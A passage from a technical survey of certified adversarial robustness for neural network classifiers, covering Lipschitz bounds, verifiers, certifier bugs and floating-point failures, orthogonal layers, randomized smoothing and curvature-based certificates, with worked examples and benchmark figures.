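because the output moves in the same direction as the input and no further. LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative weight $t_i$ and adds them up. It then looks for the smallest $L$ such that some choice of weights satisfies

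$$\|\Delta F\|^2 - L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 \;\le\; 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta\sigma_i(\Delta\sigma_i-\Delta z_i)$$

for all possible differences. The right side is never positive, so the scores can move at most $L$ times as far as the input. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, finding this $L$ is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that standard solvers can handle. An earlier form of LipSDP also allowed weights that couple pairs of units, but this version has counterexamples. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one separate weight per unit to avoid them.

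The method still overestimates $L$, partly because it doesn't use the biases. In the example above, both units switch on at $x = 0$, so the true maximum slope is 1. A slope of 3 would need a region where the first unit is on and the second is off. Suitable biases could create such a region, so a bound computed without the biases has to cover that case.

Solving one large program also becomes slow for deep networks. ECLipsE splits it layer by layer into a sequence of smaller programs, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends that approach to local bounds. Kuang and colleagues compared ECLipsE with the product of norms on an MNIST network with three layers of width 100. The product gave $L$ = 26.78, and ECLipsE gave 17.88 after 4 minutes 46 seconds. The lower bound makes every certified radius about 50% larger. They expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE.

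Rescaling the weights achieves more than half of this improvement in much less time. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, but can alter the product of norms. Kuang and colleagues searched for the rescaling that minimizes this product and reached 21.94 in 31 seconds. So part of the product bound's looseness comes from how the weights are scaled.

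### Verifiers that bound the margin directly

Other incomplete verifiers bound the margin itself over all allowed perturbations, without using $L$. Interval bound propagation, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses in training, starts with the range of each input feature and computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take, layer by layer. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, the decision is safe. This is fast, but it ignores how units depend on each other, so even a unit minus an exact copy of itself gets a range wider than zero. Convex relaxations keep some of these dependencies by replacing each ReLU with linear or semidefinite constraints. Semidefinite relaxations are usually tighter but much slower. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026)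 reduces the computation by covering all rival classes in one program instead of solving one for each. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) runs a fast linear verifier first and a semidefinite one only on the inputs that remain. On an MNIST network for which attacks put robust accuracy at no more than 48%, the semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of inputs in 156 minutes, and the combination certified 36% in 72 minutes. The semidefinite verifier certified fewer inputs because its solver, though tighter in principle, often failed to converge.

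Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared a global gradient bound with DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxations. In exact arithmetic, the gradient bound gave a certified accuracy of 79.5% on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, against DeepPoly's 49.4%. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly did better, with 41.3% against 36.0%. Murray's full certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while DeepPoly took at least 92 milliseconds on a graphics processor. DeepPoly had the easier task, because it checked an ℓ∞ box that fits inside the ℓ2 ball. The networks had been trained for gradient-bound certificates, which favours the gradient bound, so either method's advantage might not hold for networks trained in another way.

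### Why sampled gradients do not give a certificate

CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues published in 2018, avoids loose bounds on $L$ by estimating it from the gradient at many points. It draws random points in a ball around the input, computes the norm of the margin's gradient at each, and records the largest value in each batch of points. Even the largest sampled value will usually be below the true maximum, so CLEVER fits an extreme-value distribution to the batch maxima and uses the distribution's upper limit as its estimate of $L$. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives a radius that is often much larger than one based on a proven bound. But the radius is too large if the estimate of $L$ is too low, so it isn't a formal certificate, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* notes.

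Goodfellow objected later in 2018 that gradient masking can cause this error. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to one of eight grey levels before classifying the image. Its scores then change only where a pixel crosses a rounding threshold, and a random point almost never lies exactly on one, so every sampled gradient is zero. The estimated $L$ is then zero and the estimated radius is infinite, although a small change that pushes several pixels across their thresholds may flip the decision. CLEVER would fail on the same defences that cause gradient-based attacks to miss adversarial examples, which is where a reliable lower bound is most needed.

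Weng and colleagues responded by extending their method to use a smooth approximation of the rounding step when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done in their attacks. This helps when the evaluator knows which step masks the gradient. It does not address the more basic objection that a finite sample can miss a small region where the margin falls steeply, and that no statistical fit can rule out such a region.

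### When the certifier is wrong

If a program computes $L$ incorrectly, its certificates can be false even though the theorem is correct. Power iteration, a common method for finding a spectral norm, starts with a random vector $v$, repeatedly multiplies it by $W^\top W$, and returns the stretch $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$. $W$ stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the returned value approaches the norm from below. Stopping early gives an $L$ that is too small and a radius that is too large.

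The matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 3. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration estimates this norm as 2.236, then 2.984. Starting from (0, 1), it gives 1 at every step, which makes the certified radius three times too large. Random starts make the second case unlikely, but the estimate is still never an upper bound. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces $W$ by $W^\top W$ several times, takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, and undoes the repeated squaring with more square roots. For the same matrix, it gives 3.162, then 3.009, then 3.0001.

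Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found more serious problems in the program that Leino and colleagues released to certify networks with gradient bounds. A mistake in its power iteration produced far too small a value for layers with small weights. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The network's function and its true $L$ stayed the same, but the program reported the false figure of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58 mentioned earlier. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682.

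They also found that the program certified any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knew the weights could find such an input by gradient descent. Anyone who publishes a network could use the first flaw to claim robustness the network lacks, and a buyer who checked the claim with the standard program would see it confirmed.

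Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier, using Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved the code correct with a program verifier. Its bounds were nearly as tight as those of the unverified program. On an MNIST network trained to have a small $L$, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. However, computing the norms took hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

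Even this certifier assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers, but actual networks round after every operation. Murray showed that rounding can invalidate its certificates. The problem was negligible for normally trained networks. He found false certificates only at radii of around a millionth or less, and a search at the usual radii found none. But somebody who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and adjusted the next layer to subtract the effect. The two changes cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart in the common 32-bit format, so the layer's outputs lose much of their fine detail. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier issued certificates for 9,549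 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

A larger $L$ can't fix this, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's solution is to calculate a separate bound $E$ on the total rounding error for all inputs in the ball, and to certify only if

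$$f(x) > L\varepsilon + E.$$

This certifier rejected every false certificate in Murray's tests. It computes the norms in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the error, which cut the time for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to about 20 seconds. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though running the network in higher precision to measure some of the rounding error raised it to 27.52%. DeepPoly's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray counted only part of its rounding error. With networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic, neither method lost any certified accuracy.

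Murray checked the proofs by machine, but the Python program that produced these results is not verified, so it could still contain coding errors like those in the earlier certifier.

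## Classifiers built to have a small gradient

A gradient bound certifies only tiny radii for most ordinary networks, because the product of the layers' norms is far larger than the true $L$. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that the product can be fairly tight if training takes it into account. Researchers have since built classifiers whose $L$ they know before training starts. They can do this by constraining every layer of the network, or by leaving the network as it is and averaging its decisions over random noise added to the input.

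### Layers that never increase distances

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs never move further than its inputs. If $f$ and $g$ both have this property, then for any two inputs

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\| \le \|f(x)-f(x')\| \le \|x-x'\|,$$

so applying one after the other is also 1-Lipschitz. The same argument covers any number of layers. In ℓ2, the certified radius is then the gap between the top two scores divided by √2, and computing it takes a single run of the classifier.

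Dividing each layer's weights by their spectral norm is enough to make a network 1-Lipschitz, but layers that shrink distances can make the certified radius much smaller than the true distance to the boundary. If each of 20 layers shrinks the directions that matter by 10%, the scores change at only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of the rate that $L=1$ allows. The margins are then small, and the certified radius is about an eighth of the true distance. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W = I$ and leave the length of every vector unchanged.

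An ordinary training step would destroy this property. One remedy is to add a penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$ to the training loss. Brau and colleagues show that, with a suitable step size, each step on the penalty turns a singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$, so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. However, the singular values never quite reach 1, and the classification loss keeps moving them away from it, so one still has to bound the norms afterwards.

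**The Cayley map.** A stricter approach is to learn an unrestricted matrix θ and pass it through a formula that always produces an orthogonal one. Trockman and Kolter used the Cayley map for this in 2021. It starts with $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top=-A$, and computes

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists because $v\cdot Av=0$ for every vector $v$ when $A$ is skew-symmetric. This gives $v\cdot(I+A)v=\|v\|^2$, so $I+A$ sends no vector except zero to zero. Transposing $W$ gives $(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$. Since $I+A$ and $I-A$ can be multiplied in either order,

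$$W^\top W=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}=(I-A)^{-1}(I-A)(I+A)(I+A)^{-1}=I.$$

For example, let θ be a 2 by 2 matrix with ½ in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first output of this layer is $0.6x_1-0.8x_2$. Subtracting 1 gives the lender's linear margin divided by 5. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the gradient now has length 1, and the margin of the applicant at (6, 3) is 0.2, which equals the distance to the boundary. During training, $W$ stays orthogonal however gradient descent changes θ. Computing $W$ once after training and storing it makes the layer run as fast as an ordinary one.

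**Block reflectors.** Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a cheaper formula:

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where $V$ is an unrestricted matrix with fewer columns than rows. Any vector has one part in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and another at right angles to it. $W$ reverses the first part and keeps the second, so the total length stays the same. The matrix to invert has only as many rows as $V$ has columns, which saves time and memory. A matrix of this form is always symmetric, so a single layer cannot produce the rotation in the example above, although two in a row can. Lai and colleagues found that this restriction did little harm in deep networks.

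**Orthogonal updates.** Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start from an orthogonal $W$ and make every training update orthogonal as well. Each update multiplies $W$ by the matrix exponential

$$\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\dots$$

of a small skew-symmetric matrix $A$. The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse, so $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal. For the smallest updates, the first three terms of the series are accurate enough. The leftover errors build up, so once per pass through the data the program replaces $W$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix. This made training cheap enough for networks with up to two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues also train in low-precision arithmetic, which, as Brau and colleagues caution, makes the bound depend on rounding throughout the computation.

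### Convolutions and attention

Image classifiers usually rely on convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position. A convolution can fail to be 1-Lipschitz even if its kernel has Euclidean length 1. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and replaces each value in a row by 0.6 times itself plus 0.8 times its neighbour, so a row of equal values becomes 1.4 times as large. Hu and colleagues prove that if there is only one number at each position, a convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only when its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

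Networks have many channels, meaning many numbers at each position, which leaves more freedom. The Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, turns a wrap-around convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and each matrix mixes the channels. If all the matrices preserve length, so does the convolution. For the kernel (0.6, 0.8), each matrix is a single complex number whose size ranges from 0.2 to 1.4 depending on the frequency, so this convolution does not preserve length. Applying the Cayley map or the block reflector formula at every frequency ensures that all the matrices do. Every layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, with complex arithmetic in between. Another method builds an orthogonal convolution from the exponential series, but Lai and colleagues point out that cutting the series short can leave a layer that is not quite 1-Lipschitz.

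Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt, a network without convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of the four directions, and applies further orthogonal matrices. A shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because information could no longer move between positions. Shifting every channel lowered accuracy to 79.0%.

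The constraints need not slow a network down much. *Orthogonium* (2026) describes a software library of such layers and reports that the library's convolutions run about 10% slower than unconstrained ones on tasks the size of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs.

Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind language models and many image models, is much harder to constrain. It replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and the weights depend on products between items. Consider three items that are single numbers, 0, $s$ and $-s$, and weight them in proportion to the exponential of their product with the first. Every product is zero, so the weights are equal and the first output is 0. If the first item increases by a small amount δ, its output increases by about

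$$\frac{1+2s^2}{3}\,\delta.$$

The slope is 1 for $s=1$ and 67 for $s=10$, and it has no upper limit, so no finite $L$ holds for all inputs. Replacing the product with a negative squared distance gives a finite $L$, but it grows as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Training for large margins

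A 1-Lipschitz network can have valid certificates that are too small to be useful. Certifying an image at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a common benchmark, requires the top score to exceed every other score by at least √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. Training that only puts the scores in the right order doesn't ensure a gap that large. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help, since it raises $L$ by the same factor.

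One common loss subtracts an offset $m$ from the true class's score, divides all scores by a temperature $t$, and then applies cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. With two classes and a margin $M$, this amounts to

$$t\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(M-m)/t}\big).$$

The loss falls at a rate of ½ per unit of margin when $M=m$, but only about 0.05 once $M$ exceeds $m$ by $3t$. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on examples whose margins are still below the offset. A high temperature keeps widening margins that are already large. Brau and colleagues report that this improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

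Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every training example a large margin, because limiting $L$ also limits how flexibly the network can fit the data. An earlier loss rewarded every increase in every margin, so much of that flexibility went to examples that were already easy. Their logit annealing loss instead multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class and $\beta$ is a constant, so easy examples count for less. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing.

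Brau and colleagues compare the two kinds of network on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary ResNet-56 described earlier has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24. By the √2 formula, that radius requires a margin of about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

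With two classes, requiring $L=1$ does not rule out any decision boundary. For any boundary, one can define the margin as the signed distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. This margin is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificates are exact. The approach therefore depends on whether a network made of 1-Lipschitz layers can closely approximate such a function.

ReLUs cause difficulties even for $|x|$, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer sends $x$ to the pair $(x,-x)$, which stretches distances by √2, and adding the two outputs can stretch them by √2 again. Making both layers 1-Lipschitz requires dividing each by √2, so the network computes $|x|/2$ and its certified radii would be half what they should be. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that no ReLU network with 1-Lipschitz layers can represent $|x|$.

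The usual solution is to replace ReLUs with sorting. An activation called MaxMin splits the numbers in a layer into pairs and puts the larger of each pair first. This reordering doesn't change the length of the vector. For the absolute value, the first layer can now send $x$ to $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$, which MaxMin turns into $(|x|/\sqrt2,\,-|x|/\sqrt2)$. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, giving exactly $|x|$. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with this kind of sorting can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function when distance is measured in ℓ∞. Brau and colleagues note that the proof does not carry over directly to ℓ2, the norm that most certificates use.

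ReLUs also work if each layer adds its result to its own input, as residual networks do. One such layer computes

$$x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b),$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the spectral norm, and is 1-Lipschitz for any non-zero θ. In one dimension, with $\theta=1$ and $b=0$, it gives $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, so a single layer produces the absolute value at full slope, apart from the sign. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has proved the equivalent for networks with several outputs, which is the form that classifiers with more than two classes take.

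The choice of activation seems to matter less in practice than these results might suggest, at least among activations that preserve length. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Replacing this activation with MaxMin lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.7%.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives percentages for LipNeXt and BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from block reflector layers. All radii are ℓ2 distances. "Generated data" means that training also used images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

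| Dataset | Network | Generated data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
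| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 allows each to change by only 0.65 brightness levels if all change equally. The attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier could usually change each input by up to eight levels, about twelve times as much.

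On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt certifies about three percentage points more images than earlier networks at a radius of 36/255, but those networks were trained without generated data. BRONet trained with generated data comes within half a point of LipNeXt, with 86 million parameters compared with LipNeXt's two billion. LipNeXt's advantage in accuracy on unaltered images is larger, at nearly five points. Hu and colleagues also trained a version for a radius of 1, which certified 22.4% of images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. This version's accuracy on unaltered images was 41.0%, 16 points below the version trained for the smaller radius.

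The same trade-off appears between architectures. Among networks trained without generated data, an older one called AOL has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 (49.0%), but it classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

### How much more data would help

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) argue that robust classifiers need far more training data than ordinary ones. In their experiments with 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255. They also found that these networks could fit their training images robustly, so the difficulty was generalizing this robustness to new images.

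One of their theorems shows how much more data a robust classifier can need. Suppose an input has $d-1$ features that are each 1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of them. One more feature equals a tiny number δ for one label and −δ for the other. An ordinary classifier can always get the label right from this last feature. A robust classifier can't use it, because a change of size δ erases it, so it has to learn the arbitrary rule one combination at a time. With $d = 17$, the first 16 features have 65,536 combinations, and 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. On average over all possible rules, no learning method then gets a robust accuracy above 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

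Prach and Lampert found a similar but less extreme pattern in the natural images of CIFAR-10. When they kept only the directions in which the images vary very little, ordinary networks still classified the images well. These directions are useless to a robust classifier because a small perturbation can outweigh the variation along them.

Lai and colleagues blame limited flexibility, while Prach and Lampert blame a shortage of data. LipNeXt's results suggest that the cause depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 without generated data, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. One would expect this if data were the limit. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, so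 network size was still limiting certified accuracy there.

An extra generated image seems to raise certified accuracy much less than an extra real one. BRONet used four million generated images for CIFAR-10, about 80 times the original training set of 50,000, or more than six doublings. At five points per doubling, certified accuracy should have risen by over 30 points, but it rose by less than eight. The trend must flatten at some point, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but that probably doesn't explain such a large shortfall.

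### Averaging a classifier over noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into one with a known gradient bound. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs the base classifier on the noisy input, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier picks the class the base classifier chooses most often. Let $p_A(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier chooses class $A$ when the input is $x$ plus noise. Because this probability averages over the noise, it varies smoothly with $x$, even though the base classifier's decision changes abruptly at its boundary.

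To bound its gradient, let $h$ be 1 where the base classifier chooses $A$ and 0 elsewhere, so that $p_A(x)$ is the average of $h(x+\sigma Z)$ for a standard Gaussian vector $Z$. In the direction of a unit vector $u$, the slope of $p_A$ is

$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\sigma Z)\,(u\cdot Z)\big].$$

For a given value of $p_A$, the slope of $p_A$ in the direction $u$ is largest when the base classifier chooses $A$ exactly where $u\cdot Z$ is highest, so its boundary is flat and perpendicular to $u$. The slope is then $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, has slope $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))$ at $p_A$. The product of these two slopes is $1/\sigma$, so $\Phi^{-1}(p_A(x))$ never changes faster than $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever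 the base classifier is.

The certified radius follows by the same reasoning as for any gradient bound. Treat $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ as the margin between the top class and a rival $B$. Each term changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$, so the margin falls at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$, and the radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier chooses $A$ for 90% of noisy copies of an image and $B$ for the other 10%. The two probits are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noise vector has length $0.5\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 28, which is more than 40 times the certified radius. The base classifier therefore has to classify very noisy images, and researchers usually train it on them or remove some of the noise first. Increasing σ gives a larger radius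 for the same probabilities, but it also hides more of the image, which makes the base classifier less consistent.

Smoothing puts no constraint on the architecture, so it works with transformers. Nobody has certified transformers as effectively by constraining their layers. The certificate from smoothing applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier run on its own.

### The price in samples and certainty

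Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so we have to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which counts how many copies the classifier assigns to each class and uses an exact confidence interval for the probabilities. If the classifier assigns 9,000 of 10,000 copies to $A$, then $p_A$ is at least about 0.890 with 99.9% confidence. Using this lower bound instead of 0.9 reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.61.

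The number of samples matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all $n$ copies are classified as $A$, the lower bound on $p_A$ at a failure rate of α is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1%, the largest certifiable radius is 1.23 with 1,000 samples, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000, so each tenfold increase in computation adds less than 0.4. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one run, and its certified radius is not limited by the number of samples.

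According to Hu and colleagues, the classifier usually has to be run thousands to tens of thousands of times per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. They also object that a certificate can be false by chance. Studies typically keep the probability of this below 0.1%, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses, and they argue that lowering it takes many more samples. But when the vote is unanimous, cutting the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius takes only twice as many samples, since $\alpha^{1/n}$ stays the same when both $\log\alpha$ and $n$ double. Running the classifier thousands of times for every decision is the more serious drawback.

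A comparison of the two constructions' accuracy would be useful. Hu and colleagues chose the radius of 1 on ImageNet because studies of smoothing use it, but they compared LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks.

### Adding the gradient of the averaged score

The standard certificate for smoothing uses only the values of the averaged scores at the input. It assumes the worst base classifier consistent with those values, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, also measure the gradient of the averaged score, which can rule out this worst case.

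In the example with σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, the gradient can have length at most 0.351, and only a flat boundary gives this length. If the measured gradient is exactly this long, the boundary must be flat and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving straight towards the boundary still changes the decision after a distance of 0.64, so the ℓ2 radius is no larger than before. But moving parallel to the boundary never changes the decision, which the standard certificate cannot establish.

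Knowing the gradient makes a large difference in ℓ1, where the size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Without the gradient, the certified ℓ1 radius is also 0.64, because changing a single pixel value by that much might be enough to cross the boundary. If the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 inputs, crossing the boundary takes a total change of 0.64 × √3,072, or about 35.

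The ℓ2 radius grows only if the gradient is shorter than the maximum, and even then not by much. The gain is largest when the gradient is zero. The worst base classifier with $p_A$ = 0.9 then chooses $A$ between two parallel flat boundaries equally far from the input, and the radius is 0.82, a gain of 28%. At $p_A$ = 0.99, the gain is at most about 11%, so images with larger certified radii benefit proportionally less.

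Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit this pattern. They report significant gains for ℓ1 perturbations and for ℓ2 perturbations restricted to one colour channel, but smaller gains for general ℓ2 perturbations. They estimate only the few quantities needed for the certificate, such as the gradient's length, because estimating the whole gradient from noisy votes would take far too many samples in high dimensions.

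They also prove that the derivatives of the averaged score at one input, taken together, determine the score everywhere. In principle, those derivatives would give the exact region in which the top class keeps more than half the votes. A certificate that used them would also not be subject to earlier proofs that the certified ℓ∞ radius must shrink as the number of inputs grows, since those proofs assume that the certificate uses only the scores' values. Their experiments use no derivatives beyond the first.

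## Certifying a prediction with a bound on the curvature

A gradient bound has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere a perturbation can reach, although the slope at the input is often much gentler. A curvature bound limits how quickly the margin can become steeper nearby, so a certificate can start from the gradient at the input. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced such certificates for neural networks. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) later gave a closed-form expression for the certified radius.

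### From a curvature bound to a safe radius

Write $f$ for the margin at the input $x$ and $g$ for the norm of its gradient there. Suppose that every eigenvalue of the margin's Hessian lies between $-K$ and $K$. A fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the gradient has changed by at most $Kt\|\delta\|$, so the margin falls at a rate of at most $(g+Kt\|\delta\|)\|\delta\|$. Adding this up from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives

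$$f(x+\delta)\;\ge\; f-g\|\delta\|-\tfrac12K\|\delta\|^2.$$

The right side stays positive until $\|\delta\|$ reaches

$$r=\frac{-g+\sqrt{g^2+2Kf}}{K},$$

so $r$ is a certified radius.

The same bound also limits how quickly a slope can flatten out. After a distance $s$ straight against the gradient, the margin is at most $f-gs+\tfrac12Ks^2$. This reaches zero at

$$s=\frac{g-\sqrt{g^2-2Kf}}{K},$$

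provided that $g^2\ge 2Kf$. The decision boundary is then at most this far away, and Entesari and colleagues call the result an attack certificate. If $g^2<2Kf$, the slope might vanish before the margin is used up, and the formula guarantees nothing.

Take $f=1$, $g=2$ and $K=1$. The decision is safe up to $\sqrt6-2$, or about 0.449, and some perturbation of size at most $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.586, is certain to flip it. The linear estimate, $f/g=0.5$, lies between these two distances. With only $f$ and a global gradient bound of 5, the certified radius would be 0.2. The curvature bound $K$ also limits the gradient's norm to $2+R$ within a distance $R$. Using this local limit gives a certified radius of about 0.414, slightly less than 0.449 because it assumes the steepest slope in the ball over the whole distance.

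For the applicant at (6, 3) and the lender's curved margin, $f=1$, $g=5$ and $K=2$. The curvature certificate is 0.193, a local gradient bound gives 0.188, and the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.195.

The derivation works in any norm if $g$ is the dual norm of the gradient and $K$ limits how fast the gradient changes in that dual norm. Most available bounds on $K$ are for ℓ2. Converting one to ℓ∞ gives a much weaker certificate, because with $n$ inputs the curvature term becomes $\tfrac12Kn\varepsilon^2$, and $n$ is in the thousands even for a small colour image.

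A certificate that leaves out the gradient term can be false. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) reports this error in a published formula that uses only curvature to bound how much the loss can rise when the features entering a network's last layer change. For a tolerated loss increase of 0.0001, the formula gave a safe radius of 0.0299, but a change of size 0.01 raised the loss by 0.00232, 23 times the tolerance. Restoring the gradient term fixes the certificate, though it still covers only changes to those features. Extending it to the input requires a gradient bound for all the earlier layers.

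### When it certifies more than a gradient bound

Putting the gradient-bound radius $f/L$ into the inequality above shows that the curvature certificate is at least as large exactly when

$$K\le\frac{2L(L-g)}{f}.$$

With $f=1$, $g=2$ and $L=5$, the limit is 30. At $K=30$ both methods give 0.2, so in this example the curvature bound could be 30 times too large before it stopped giving the better result.

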